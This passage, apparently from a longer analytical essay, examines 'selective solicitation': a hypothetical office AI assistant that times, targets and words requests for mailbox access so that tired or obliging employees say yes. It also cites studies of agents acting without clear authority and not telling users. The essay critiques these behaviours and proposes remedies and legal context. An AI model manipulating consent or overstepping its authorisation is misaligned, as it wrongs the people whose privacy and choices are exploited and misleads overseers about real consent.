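Peter also chooses not to write to some people, and this is how he most resembles the assistant. But he misleads only the people he writes to, so Mitchell's argument does not show that leaving people out wrongs them. The argument applies to the employees who receive the request, but only if they mistake it for a general announcement.

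The accounts come closest to agreeing about the wording of requests, and they differ mainly over intention. An assistant that picks among ten honest wordings may send an employee the one they misread. This is trickery only if the developers know it is happening and want the resulting yeses, since otherwise nobody is trying to mislead the employee. It is a clear case of indifference, because the assistant's forecast is the same whether or not the employee understands the message. Mitchell's complaint applies if, in requests to people who would mind, the assistant doesn't mention that it will read private messages.

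The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation has no exact definition. On his view, an influence is closer to the clear cases of manipulation the more features it shares with them, such as exploiting a vulnerability, being hard to see through, or departing from what people expect in the situation. Asking Ben because he is worn out has all three features, while asking Ana, who would agree at any time, has almost none. Cohen's view fits the cases better than any single definition in the table, but it doesn't settle where manipulation begins.

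### Whether indifference proves too much

Asking Ana may be manipulative only on Klenk's account. The assistant chose her, the hour and the words because they made a yes likely, and it would have done the same even if the message had told her nothing useful. But nothing seems wrong with her answer. An account that puts her case in the same category as Ben's may be too broad, and Klenk admits that it is hard to avoid calling too many AI systems manipulative.

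Klenk's main defence is that "manipulation" need not be a term of criticism. Parents often get young children to do things without explaining why, and lovers may legitimately manipulate each other. On this view, an act is either manipulative or not, but whether it is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion. Asking Ana could therefore be harmless manipulation. This is consistent, but it makes the verdict much less useful. If Ana's case and Ben's are both manipulation, something else has to explain why only Ben's is troubling.

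The account is more useful as a test of what the asker does when a clearer request would get fewer yeses. Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Developers who send a plain message, although a vaguer one would get more yeses, are not indifferent to whether it reveals reasons. If they then sent it only to people like Ana, it would be hard to call that manipulation, because the message would still be meant to explain the offer.

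If the assistant would have sent the vaguer message whenever it worked better, then it was indifferent towards Ana too, and she was lucky. Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk with no regard for the truth. A bullshitter sometimes says true things, and a listener who believes one of them isn't harmed, though the speaker's habits are still at fault. So the strict reading identifies a real fault in the assistant, but it doesn't reliably show which employees have a complaint.

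### The objection that everyone does this

Children ask the more lenient parent, and people wait until a friend is in a good mood before asking to borrow a tent. If these acts are innocent, it seems unfair to call the assistant manipulative for doing the same thing with better data about who will say yes and when.

The child does nothing improper to the lenient parent, who hears an ordinary request and answers it. Only the stricter parent, whose refusal the child has avoided, might have a complaint. Unlike the child, the friend who asks for the tent does use the owner's mood. But good moods don't usually stop people from thinking, and the owner may just be more willing to lend things when cheerful. Someone who waits until a friend is grieving to ask for a large loan is also choosing the moment, and few people would excuse that on the ground that everyone chooses when to ask.

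So the practice is not always innocent, even among friends. The assistant may still differ from the friend with the tent in some way that matters, and the best way to find out is to change one thing about the friend at a time.

Suppose the tent's owner is as changeable as Carla. A friend who reads moods perfectly will get a yes more often than one who reads them moderately well, but both do the same kind of thing. The difference in kind is between knowing something about the owner's mood and knowing nothing. Brandon knew nothing about Alice's mood, so he could not have used it. Once an asker knows something, greater accuracy only makes the practice more serious, though it can make it much more so, because the owner loses nearly all the protection that came from the asker's bad guesses.

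If the moderately skilful friend made well-timed requests to 1,000 people like Carla, the timing would win about 350 extra yeses. The practice as a whole would matter more, but each request would still be the same kind of act as asking to borrow one tent. The total could also mislead people about how much support there is, but that objection would be just as strong if nobody had been manipulated.

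Repeating the requests to one person also makes the wrong more serious. Graff holds that autonomy comes in degrees, so an assistant that used several of Ben's Thursdays to get his mail, weekend shifts and holiday dates would wrong him more than one that used a single Thursday.

Manipulation is easier to excuse when both people can do it. Friends can usually read each other, and the owner of the tent may try the same trick next month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some manipulation, such as misdirection in games, is not wrong, and friends may tolerate a little of this from each other much as players do. That excuse is weaker if only one of them can read the other's moods, and weaker still in an office where the assistant studies 1,000 people who have no similar way to study it.

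Giving the employees the same ability would not solve the problem. If each of them had a program that predicted when the manager would approve a pay rise, the office would be fairer, but Ben would still have agreed to the mailbox request because he was worn out. The fact that only the manager can make such predictions therefore removes a possible excuse and makes the act more serious, but it does not change whether the act is manipulation.

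**Concealment.** The friend may say, "I waited until you were cheerful", and the owner may laugh and lend the tent anyway. Most friends wouldn't mention it, but the owner could easily guess. If the owner asks "Why today?" and the friend says there is no reason, the friend is lying, which is a different kind of act from waiting. In the assistant's case, which lies between silence and lying, Ben doesn't ask because he doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

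Hiding the reason for a request's timing can make the request manipulative even if the asker doesn't lie. This happens when the request fails the disclosure test, meaning that the person would have refused if they had known the reason. The asker is then relying on the person's ignorance as well as their mood. But a request can be unacceptable even when the asker hides nothing, as with the rival who tempted the recovering alcoholic.

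Of the four differences, only concealment can make the assistant's act different in kind from the friend's, and only in some cases. The other three make it more serious. The objection is right that nobody should condemn a request merely because the asker expected a yes. But it doesn't show that the assistant's conduct is as trivial as the friend's, because all four differences may apply at once, and the assistant would wait until someone is exhausted as readily as until they are in a good mood.

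### Manipulation that leaves consent standing

Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. On Klenk's account, friends, lovers and parents manipulate people all the time. If that is right and all manipulated consent is invalid, the friend who waited for a good mood before asking for the tent has no more right to it than a thief. So either some manipulated consent is valid, or we need a much narrower account of manipulation.

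There are also doubts about whether manipulation always undermines autonomy, which is the usual explanation of why it would undermine consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy more than he undermines it, although another way of helping her would have been better. If she also agrees to let him drive her to a friend's house, it would be strange to say that he takes her there without her consent.

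When manipulated consent is invalid, the reason is usually more specific than the manipulation itself. For instance, the person may have misunderstood the request or been too tired to take it in. Either would invalidate the consent even if it had happened by accident.

If Ben understood the request, his consent probably stands even if the assistant manipulated him. Whether it did still matters, because manipulation would give him a complaint that he would not have if the assistant had picked the hour at random. The complaint would be against the developers, who knew that their system looked for hours like that one and left it running.

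## Rules for asking that do not depend on the expected answer

A selective solicitor asks the people who seem likely to say yes. Someone who chose whom to ask by the value of information would often ask different people.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an act gains *b* if the person approves of it and costs *c* if they don't, and the chance of approval is *p*. Someone who decides without asking can act, which gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, or do nothing, which gains zero. Someone who asks first and gets a truthful answer acts only after a yes, and gains *pb*. The value of the answer is the difference between *pb* and the better of the two options without it, which is the smaller of

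*pb* and (1 − *p*)*c*.

Someone who doesn't ask will do nothing when *p* is low and go ahead when *p* is high. The value of asking therefore comes from allowing welcome acts when *p* is low and preventing unwelcome ones when it is high.

Reading someone's mail against their wishes is much worse than missing a chance to schedule their work better, so let *b* be 1 and *c* be 10. The value of an answer then peaks at about 0.91, when *p* is 10/11, and falls to 0.10 when *p* is 0.99 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.999. The office assistant would prefer to ask the people at the top of that range, but it would learn least from their answers. With a perfect forecast, it would learn nothing from any of its 500 yeses. The contrast is weaker when forecasts are poor. For example, an answer is worth 0.50 from an employee with a forecast of 0.95, slightly more than the 0.40 from one with a forecast of 0.4.

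### Agents that ask in order to find out

Several research groups built agents around this idea in 2026. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model list what the user might want and assign each possibility a probability. The model then simulates the answers to each question it could ask and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It subtracts a fixed penalty for taking the user's time, and asks the best question only if the result is positive.

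This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model is confident enough. One test mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10. When the penalty for each question was small, the rule scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. A confidence threshold requires the same confidence for both tasks, although a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as many points.

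*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also allows for users who correct mistakes afterwards. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, its agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the agent asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. That is sensible for answers to questions, but if an assistant has already read a private letter, correcting it afterwards does not restore the user's privacy.

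Models are still poor at recognising which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records, such as a driver finishing early. The researchers calculated how much each fact could affect the plan, and included similar-sounding facts that made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

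In the same study, after an agent submitted a wrong plan, human operators left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues relied on simulated users, so their agent might learn less per question from real ones.

The best time to ask can also depend on how much attention the person has to spare. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the others in the queue. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's policy cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The policy decides when to ask based on the work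 and the person's availability, without predicting whether the answer will be favourable.

### A yes also gives permission

These agents mostly ask about facts and preferences, where a no can be as useful as a yes. A request for permission can also give the agent the right to act, which the value of information does not measure. When *p* is 0.999, an answer is worth only 0.01, so an assistant that subtracted 0.02 for each interruption would read the mail without asking. If it did this to 1,000 employees with that forecast, it could expect to read one mailbox against its owner's wishes and the other 999 without permission.

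If an assistant may not act without a yes, its only alternative to asking is to do nothing. A request is therefore worth the full *pb* to it, and the part of that value that doesn't come from information comes from having permission.

| Chance of a yes | Worth as information | Worth as permission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
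| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The total rises with *p*, so a system that needs permission tends to ask people who will give it. A rule against uninformative questions would be the wrong remedy, because it would stop the assistant from asking Ana, who is happy to agree but must still decide for herself.

The agent design in *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has one part that estimates how willing the person is and a separate part, the permission ledger, that records what the person has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified yes, change or withdrawal can alter the ledger, and no expected benefit can override it.

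*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard to whether a user authorised an agent's act. Silence, an enthusiastic question, an earlier approval for different work, and the agent's own reading of the user do not count as authorisation.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for acting on a user's instruction. For each assumption behind the act, the agent must have seen that it is true, the user must have settled it when asked, or the agent must disclose it while the act can still be undone. A prediction that Ana would agree meets none of these conditions. The paper compares the standard with American agency law, under which someone who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

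In one test, 36 older models received requests such as cancelling a reservation under a particular name. The models went ahead in 54% of runs when the search results reported two matching reservations but showed only one, and in 20% when the results showed both. The newest Claude and GPT models never went ahead in either case, so at least some current agents stop when the evidence they see casts doubt on their authority.

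### Skipping the request because a yes is expected

The opposite of selective solicitation is to skip the request when approval seems likely. Wu and colleagues designed their permission assistant to do this. It wrongly predicted a yes for 15.2% of the requests that participants refused.

If the office assistant had the same error rates and 275 of the 1,000 employees would agree, it would open about 234 mailboxes whose owners approved and 110 whose owners did not, so nearly a third of its reading would be unwelcome. The share was much lower in the study because participants approved most requests. A selective solicitor with the same forecasts would send 344 requests and receive 110 refusals. It would read nobody's mail without permission, so its forecasting errors would take a moment of people's attention but would not violate their privacy.

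Skipping requests has a benefit, because people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found five that predict what the user would allow from context, such as the current instruction, without asking the user to state a policy. If these predictions remove trivial requests, people may read the remaining ones more carefully.

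An automated risk check also reduces the number of requests, but it tests whether an act is dangerous or goes beyond the task rather than predicting the user's answer. An agent can reasonably rely on such a check to take a harmless step in a task the user has already authorised, but the check can't replace permission that nobody has given. For example, reading someone's mail may be safe and still require their consent.

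An agent can also reuse an earlier yes for similar actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system in which users set the bounds of a permission, and the agent stops asking about actions within them. In a study with 16 participants, these permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions. Fourteen participants said they would let a model decide whether to ask, but only for low-stakes tasks, and one would not use such a mode at all. The group is too small to show what people in general want. Reusing a yes is easier to defend than predicting one, provided the user understood the bounds.

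### Whom to ask, and when

The simplest remedy is to ask whenever an action requires permission, whatever answer is expected. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) follows this rule in a system for running scientific computing jobs. Its agents can read logs freely and edit files in the user's project folders, but they always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off routine confirmations.

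The office assistant would ask each employee for permission to use their mail when it first needed it to schedule something. That would stop it from skipping Ana or waiting for Ben's resistance to drop. But it might need Ben's mail most when he has a backlog, so the request could still reach him late on Thursday. An assistant that judges its own needs could also decide it doesn't need the mail until it predicts a yes, so somebody else should define what triggers a request.

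A refusal also has to last. If the assistant asked once a week, the 500 employees who would never agree would together have to refuse 26,000 times a year. Many might stop reading the messages, as Anthropic's testers apparently did after dozens of requests.

Another rule is to **ask everyone entitled to decide**. This gives people a chance to refuse, bargain or object together, and it gives the manager an accurate count. In the example where some employees find refusing hard, the manager would record 275 yeses from 1,000 requests instead of 95 from 100. If each message takes half a minute to read and answer, the 900 extra requests would take the staff about seven and a half hours in total. That is reasonable for a decision about everyone's private mail, but too much for a trivial favour.

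The rule doesn't settle what to do when people who share a mailbox disagree, and it is unclear whether it covers outsiders who write to the staff. For small matters, a company could instead ask a random sample of employees. A sample of 100 would usually show how popular the arrangement is to within about eight percentage points. The assistant could then ask only those it expects to agree among everyone else, without misleading the manager.

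**Fixed or random times** stop the assistant from choosing the moment. A fixed time is easier to audit, but somebody could choose four o'clock on Thursday because most people are tired then. Random times avoid that bias and produce better evidence. Tang, Cao and colleagues suggest randomising interventions, where ethical, and recording the probability of each choice so researchers can tell what difference the timing made.

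The drawback is that neither rule lets the asker choose a time that helps people decide. Duflo and colleagues' field officer would have sold less fertiliser by visiting farmers on random dates. In the office, employees could choose the time, for instance by asking to receive such requests on Monday mornings. This would keep the benefit of good timing without leaving the choice to an asker who wants a yes.

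The assistant could also **confirm later and allow withdrawal**. After asking Ben on Thursday, it would ask again at a random time the following week and stop reading unless he agreed again. The timing has to be random because an assistant that chose it would wait for another Thursday, when it expects Ben to say yes.

The table applies some of these rules to the original 1,000 employees, assuming perfect forecasts. Of these employees, 200 would always agree, 300 would agree in one half-day out of ten, and 500 would never agree.

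| Rule | People asked | Mailboxes open afterwards | Recorded rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective solicitation | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Everyone, at the best time for each | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Random time, but the assistant may stay silent | 230 | 230 | 100% |
| Everyone, at a random time | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |
| Selective solicitation, then confirmation at a random time | 500, each twice | 230 | 46% at the second request |

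If a rule fixes only one of the assistant's choices, the assistant can still exploit the others. If it must ask everyone but may choose the time, it still opens 500 mailboxes. If the time is random but it may stay silent, it opens only 230 but still reports a perfect record. Random confirmation also reduces the number to 230 without disturbing the 500 people who would never agree, though the record still omits their views. If the assistant waited for the second yes before opening any mailbox, it would avoid reading the other 270 for a week.

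Withdrawal also has to work technically, even if the agent has already passed the permission to other software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one solution, which ties each authorisation to a version number. Withdrawing the approval can change the number, and the system then rejects any action that relies on the old one. But Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission at all.

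People also can't object to something they haven't heard about, so a right to reverse a decision is of little use if the agent doesn't tell them there is something to reverse. Zhao and colleagues let 13 older agents take actions that could be undone. Of the 12 that acted despite a sign of a second matching record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### Wording, openness and who does the filtering

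**Having someone else write the request** stops the assistant from searching for the wording that each person will misread. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which separate software, called a mediator, writes the confirmation request from the proposed action and the current records. The customer has to reply with the exact word "CONFIRM", so giving a reason for a cancellation, for example, does not authorise it. Each confirmation covers only one execution of the action.

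In the earlier example with ten honest wordings, using one fixed wording would cut the number of employees who could be misled from about 400 to 50. Testing several versions beforehand and keeping the one people understand best could lower that number further. But a standard message may leave out the reason that matters most to a particular employee. An employer's standard text can also be slanted, so it might be better for staff representatives to write or approve it.

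The rule doesn't control what the assistant does before the official request. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) states this limit for a system in which an agent drafts a data-sharing policy and a human must approve it. The design prevents the agent from issuing the approval but does not address whether the agent can influence the person who does. The office assistant could likewise spend a week mentioning Ben's scheduling problems and then send him a neutrally worded form. Apple's one-button rule addresses a related problem on phones but covers only the screen immediately before the request.

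**Disclosing the forecast** stops an asker from relying on people not knowing why they were chosen. Like the disclosure test, it may lead to fewer yeses, and it does little for someone too tired to read or too obliging to refuse. It might also add pressure, because "I predicted that you would agree" can sound like an expectation. The asker should therefore also tell the employee that they are free to wait.

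**Logging the requests that the assistant considered but did not make** would help a manager or auditor more than it would help Ben. In the example where the assistant asks only 100 employees, the log would show 900 others with forecasts of 0.2. The forecasts add up to 95 expected yeses from the first group and 180 from the second. That total, 275 out of 1,000, is a much better guide to what the staff think than 95 out of 100.

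But the log can't show whether the forecast of 0.2 is right. As Tang, Cao and colleagues explain, no statistical reweighting can recover the results of actions that a system never takes. To check the forecast, the assistant would have to ask a random sample of the 900.

The log would also be sensitive, because it would list which employees are easily persuaded and when. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that records kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. The manager should therefore see only totals, and an independent auditor could check the individual entries.

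The last remedy is to **let each person's software filter requests**, as Chrome does for its users. The assistant would send its request to all 1,000 employees, and each employee's software would control when it appears. Ben could set his to hold non-urgent requests until Monday. The assistant would no longer control who is reached or when, but employees would still avoid bad interruptions. The filter should be allowed to delay a request but not to agree to it on the employee's behalf, since that would bring back the problem of skipped requests.

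This works only if the filter serves the employee. If the employer runs both programs, it can set the filter to let requests through when people are most likely to agree. Designers have paid little attention to that possibility, and only one system in Michael and Roesner's survey treated the agent's provider as a possible adversary. A filter can also hide something the person would have wanted, and it does nothing about slanted wording.

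For a one-off decision about private mail, a company could reasonably combine several of these rules. The assistant would send everyone the same approved text, at a random time or a time each person had chosen, and ask those who agreed to confirm a week later. If 230 people had to confirm, this would take the staff about ten hours in total. An agent that needs dozens of small permissions a day would have to rely more on permissions with clear limits, random checks and honest reporting.

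### What EU law requires

European Union law includes versions of some of these rules, but none of the main ones requires an asker to approach people it expects to refuse.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions. It allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on particular practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. An asker who waits until a yes is likely and then asks once avoids that practice. Restricting repeated requests may encourage this kind of selection, because an asker with only one chance has more reason to wait until a yes is likely. The ban also excludes practices that data-protection or unfair-commercial-practices law already covers, and it does not apply to an internal office assistant,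 which is not an online platform.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more directly relevant to the mailbox example. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Ben could therefore end the assistant's access on Friday, although this would not make Thursday's reading unlawful. The regulation does not require the assistant to ask him again. An employer also has to tell staff the purposes for which it processes their personal data. If it uses their past behaviour to predict their answers, it should include that among the purposes.

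The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer. Under its guidelines, consent at work is valid only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences. In the example, refusal carries no penalty, but a real employer would have to show this. Otherwise its 500 yeses might not count as legal consent, whether or not the assistant chose whom to ask.

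Two bans in the EU's AI Act might seem to apply to selective solicitation. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025, but only to systems that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The first ban is also limited to systems that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

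Ben's case might meet some of these conditions, since he would have refused at almost any other time. But a well-timed, truthful question is hard to call a purposefully manipulative technique, and letting software read his mail for scheduling would probably not cause him significant harm. The second ban fits even less well, because being busy or finding it hard to say no is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. It might apply if a system singled out people in severe financial difficulty and persuaded them to accept something ruinous. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on these bans distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion and keep the requirement of significant harm.

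A separate ban in the AI Act has no such harm condition and forbids systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. An assistant could not lawfully use Ben's tone of voice to tell when he is worn down, but it could still infer much the same thing from his calendar and backlog.

The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that it would ban "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make, and set fines of up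 to 6% of global turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not protect employees from their employer's assistant. It could matter for a shopping assistant that waits for the right moment to ask a customer for access to their mail. It is uncertain whether a single polite request could count as a dark pattern, since the usual examples involve a false statement or an obstructive design. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.
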